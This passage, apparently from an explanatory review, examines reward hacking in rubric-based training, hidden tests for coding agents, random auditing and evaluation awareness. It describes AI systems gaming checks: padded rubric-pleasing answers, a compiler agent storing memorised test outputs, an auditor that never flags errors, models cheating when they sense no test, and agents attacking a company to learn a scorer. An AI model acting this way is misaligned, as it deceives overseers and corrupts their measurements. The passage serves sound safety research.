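| Medical | About half | 68.5% | 30.1% | 31.5% |
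| Science | None | 87.6% | 50.4% | 67.5% |
| Science | About half | 86.9% | 57.4% | 69.8% |

The training judge gave almost the same scores to models trained with and without the random draw, while the stronger judge scored the models trained with it higher, by 2 points on medicine and 7 on science. But those models also learned to fit the checks. On science, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points for the model trained on the full rubric, so the draw prevented only about a quarter of the decline. On the training questions, all four runs earned about 95% to 98% of the available reward.

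The highest scores were close, which suggests that a developer who stopped training at the right moment would gain little from the draw. But finding that moment requires a better judge than GPT-4o-mini, the one used in training, whose scores kept rising after the real improvement had stopped.

The gains were largest on criteria that are hard to satisfy with a template. In science, the stronger judge's acceptance rate rose from 41.9% to 55.9% on criteria requiring a comparison, but only from 59.5% to 63.4% on criteria requiring an example. Without the draw, every late answer to a science question ran to the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

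Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The smallest model did not improve on medicine when training ignored half of the criteria. In a separate comparison with the largest model, ignoring 60% was slightly worse than ignoring none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer. The stronger judge is also a language model and can make mistakes.

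### How a draw can affect a risk-neutral learner

The draw's effect is surprising at first, because training that maximizes average reward should respond only to the average of the possible scores. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this for their method. If each criterion is ignored with probability f, the average amount by which an answer beats the others in its group is multiplied by 1 − f and otherwise unchanged.

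Yang and colleagues attribute the benefit to noise, though they present this as an intuition that motivated the method, not as an established explanation. Suppose one answer beats its group by 4 points on a single heavily weighted criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being ignored, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3, with a standard deviation of 1. A model learns more slowly from a noisier signal, so it should be slower to learn tricks that exploit a single criterion than to learn general improvements.

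There may be another reason. As in the training that Li and colleagues analysed, the method divides each answer's lead by the spread of scores in its group, and it does so after the draw. Suppose sixteen answers differ on only one criterion, which half of them satisfy. The training step pushes towards those eight answers with a strength of 1 if the criterion counts and 0 if it doesn't, or 0.5 on average. Now suppose that eight answers satisfy every criterion and the other eight satisfy none. The push towards the better eight is 1 whichever criteria count. The draw therefore halves the average push towards a narrow trick without weakening the push towards all-round quality. But it also wouldn't weaken the push towards a trick that satisfied every criterion.

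Near-duplicate criteria cause problems for the same reason. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout and each has an even chance of being ignored, the reward for layout disappears only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and ignored each group as a whole, which removes that reward half the time. This raised the stronger judge's scores further in both subjects and at every model size. Drawing checks at random from a long list works better when the items require different things.

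### What the rubric leaves out

Drawing criteria at random from a rubric cannot make up for criteria the rubric lacks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show this limit in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, although they trained Qwen2.5-7B on fixed rubrics and so did not test randomness. For one of their medical runs, they used an accurate training judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare the trained model's answers with those from before training.

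These three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged the answers without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

The rubrics' criteria may explain much of this result. In a sample of rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to verify that a claim was true or that penalized unwanted content. A long answer full of relevant claims can satisfy many criteria of the first kind even if some of the claims are false. Answers became longer and contained more incorrect claims during training,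 but this is a correlation, and the researchers didn't retrain the model with a different balance of criteria to confirm the cause.

If developers ignored half of such a rubric at random, about 90% of the remaining weight would still reward inclusion on average. To fix this, they would have to change the rubric itself, because a random draw changes only how often each existing criterion counts. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes rubrics with loopholes from rubrics that fail to cover new kinds of gaming, and updates the criteria during training as the gaming appears. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts.

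### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers can also vary the judge. An earlier form of AI training used a *reward model*, a system trained to predict which answers people would prefer, and researchers tried combining several into an *ensemble*. Coste and colleagues (2023) reported that ensembles help against over-optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles reduce this kind of gaming but don't eliminate it.

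An ensemble of reward models helps when its members make different mistakes. Suppose a trick makes answers 2 points worse, and each of five models correctly deducts those 2 points. If one model also wrongly adds 5 points for the trick, the average score falls by 1, so training discourages the trick. But if all five wrongly add 3 points, every score rises by 1, and training favours the trick whether developers average the scores, draw one model at random or take the lowest score.

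Attackers had already defeated some randomized image classifiers by optimizing against the average over many random draws, which showed the risk of relying on randomness itself.

Later work with rubrics found that very different judges can make similar errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared training under GPT-4o-mini with training under the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about seven times as many criteria, but each type of error made up nearly the same share of both judges' mistakes. In 36% of all the wrong acceptances, the answer met only part of a requirement. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer hadn't stated, and in 29% it accepted something related to the requirement but different. The two judges may still have erred on different answers, so choosing between them at random might have prevented some gaming.

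In the medical run with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly accepted criteria that all three outside judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A developer might therefore do better with one good judge than with a random draw among weak ones, though nobody ran that comparison here.

A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from three different companies, usually preferred the trained model when judging with the rubric and the untrained one when judging without it. Combining even the best judges can't correct a mistake in the instructions they share. Picking one of the three at random for each answer would not have changed what the rubric rewarded.

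Updating the judges during training doesn't automatically solve this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model and its evaluator often adapt to each other in ways that preserve shared blind spots. Its example is a valid mathematical proof and a fabricated one that receive the same score. If every available judge scores them alike, the model gets no extra reward for finding the valid proof.

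### Hidden tests for coding agents

Software is easier to check than medical advice, because a test can run a program and compare its output with the right answer. Developers increasingly rely on such tests, since AI coding agents write more code than anyone can read. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents that pass visible tests do on hidden ones.

The benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a small program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each comes with a written description and, on average, 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. The visible tests check one feature at a time. For a database, one test might join two tables and another might group rows. The hidden tests combine these features in a single query, as the description says users will. A reference program for each task passes both sets of tests,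 so a correct solution is possible.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but often far fewer of the hidden ones. Claude Code's average pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000 lines, where at least one program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Further attempts did not reliably close the gap.

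One agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test inputs and returned memorised results. New test inputs drawn after the agent had finished would have exposed this gaming.

Most of the failures are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between the two pass rates as reward hacking, but an honest programmer who makes mistakes would also have a gap. If each feature works correctly 95% of the time and the failures are independent, a test that combines three features will pass only about 86% of the time. Less capable models had larger gaps, which lack of skill would also produce. The gap therefore shows how much the visible tests overstated the quality of the software, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from deliberate shortcuts.

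The experiment also can't show whether hidden tests deter gaming. The tests never affected the agents' scores during the work, so the agents had no reason to prepare for them. They were more like the satellite in Zou's pollution study. To test deterrence, researchers would have to reward some agents for passing a fixed set of tests and others for passing freshly drawn ones, then compare both groups on a third set.

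Such a draw would need to include combinations of features and new inputs. A program with 20 features has 1,140 possible groups of three. Suppose the researchers wrote one test for each group and drew 50 of them for every attempt. After 50 attempts, an agent that could record the tests would have seen about 89% of the pool and could store most of the answers in a table. If a test generator also changed the input data each time, the table would help little. Because each input has an exact correct output, this comes close to the conditions for checks that are hard to fake, provided the generator covers everything users need.

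### Random review of unflagged answers

Where no automatic test exists, developers can have an AI auditor read every answer and send only the suspicious ones to a more expensive judge, such as a person. But the auditor can then avoid being checked by never flagging anything. Agarwal and colleagues propose that the judge also review a random share of the unflagged answers. The random selection takes place after the answer and the auditor's decision are final, and neither the answering system nor the auditor sees it.

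Reviewing unflagged answers makes it risky for the auditor to leave an error unflagged. If the judge reviews 10% of these answers, each wrong answer has at least a 10% chance of reaching the judge, whether or not the auditor flags it. When the judge finds an unflagged error, developers can penalize the solver for making it and the auditor for missing it.

Random checks can also help estimate how many errors the auditor missed. Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers. The judge reviews all 100 and a random 90 of the other 900, and finds 60 wrong answers in the first group and 9 in the second. In total, 69 of the 190 reviewed answers are wrong, but this 36% overstates the overall error rate because the auditor chose suspicious answers to flag. Since the judge reviewed one in ten of the unflagged answers, the 9 errors there suggest about 90 among all 900. Adding the 60 flagged errors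 gives an estimated total of 150, or 15% of all answers.

Occasional review isn't enough to deter the solver. In the earlier example, a solver gained 1 by giving a misleading answer and lost 5 if it was caught. Suppose the judge condemns 90% of the misleading answers it sees, but also 10% of the honest ones. The table shows how much larger the expected penalty is for a misleading answer than for an honest one when 10% of unflagged answers are reviewed, calculated using the condition that Agarwal and colleagues derive.

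| What the auditor flags | Misleading answers reviewed | Honest answers reviewed | Extra expected penalty for misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 0.40 |
| Half of misleading answers, 5% of honest ones | 55% | 14.5% | 2.40 |
| Every honest answer, no misleading ones | 10% | 100% | −0.05 |

The extra penalty must exceed 1 to outweigh the gain, so random review works in this example only with a useful auditor. With a silent auditor, the judge would have to review more than 25% of the answers. In the last row, an auditor that flags the wrong answers makes honest answers more likely to be punished than misleading ones, and increasing the penalty would make this worse.

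Agarwal and colleagues compared fixed rewards with a system that switched among eight sets of rewards according to how two models were behaving, but they did not test random review. One 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs or declined to answer, and another looked for bugs. The researchers could run every submitted program against a set of correct tests.

Under the switching system, the share of tasks on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. Under the other methods, it ended at about 60% or slightly higher. The solver improved partly by declining tasks it would probably have got wrong. When the researchers forced it to attempt those tasks, it failed on 86% of them, compared with 58% of tasks overall. On a separate benchmark, it submitted fewer wrong programs than a solver trained with a simple reward for correct programs, but it also solved fewer tasks.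 Each method had only one training run.

One of the fixed-reward runs shows the problem that random review is meant to address. The reward penalized the auditor for accusing correct code but not for staying silent about wrong code. Partway through training, the auditor was staying silent 99.7% of the time. The researchers already knew about every error it had missed, so in this case penalizing silence about wrong code might have been enough. Random review would matter where developers don't have the resources to look for every missed error, but nobody has yet shown in this setting that it keeps an auditor reporting errors.

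### When the system can recognise a test

An unpredictable test works only if the AI system can't tell it from ordinary work. *Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's ability to tell that it is being tested. Similarly, a restaurant owner who recognised every inspector at the door could use clean pans only during inspections, however random the schedule.

Random checks are much weaker if a system can recognise tests, even imperfectly. Suppose that 100 of a system's 1,000 tasks are tests, and that it cheats only when it sees no sign of one. It recognises 80 of the tests, and also mistakes 90 of the 900 ordinary tasks for tests. It therefore cheats on 830 tasks, only 20 of which are tests. The chance that a task it cheats on is a test falls from 10% to about 2.4%, so the penalty would have to be more than 41 times the gain from cheating to deter it, instead of ten times. The developers would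 find cheating on 20% of their tests, although the system cheats on 90% of ordinary tasks.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarises evidence that leading models can distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance, and that models that remark on being tested tend to refuse more requests and get higher safety scores. In other experiments, researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested, and its willingness to comply with harmful requests changed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between remarks and scores, because the researchers caused the change. The paper separates recognising a test, saying so and acting on it, since a model can do one without the others.

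What a model writes is the easiest of these to measure. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that measured evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reported much lower figures for open models. It examined 3,000 outputs from each of six models on an honesty benchmark. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that the model had noticed a test, and most of the remaining signs were weak or ambiguous. No more than 0.2% of any model's outputs showed it adapting its behaviour to the test.

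The two results come from different models and different tests, so they don't show that evaluation awareness has declined. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the rate of recognition could be higher than the rate of remarks. Training can change how often models make such remarks. For one version of the open model Olmo 3, the share of outputs with some sign of awareness rose from 0.5% to 3.7% after training on example answers, then fell to 2.5% after training on preferences between answers.

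A system may also look for information about the checks. OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and METR, another testing organisation, reported in August that the agents seemed motivated mainly by learning how the scorer worked.

Developers can make a system's ability to detect checks less useful by randomly reviewing ordinary work after the system has finished it, as Agarwal and colleagues propose. If every task comes from a real user and the tasks to be checked are drawn only after the work is done, no feature of a task can reveal whether it will be checked. The method works better for programs and reports, which someone can examine before relying on them, than for payments or file deletions, which may be irreversible. The results must also affect later training, because a review that only measures the system's conduct gives it no incentive to do ordinary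 work properly.
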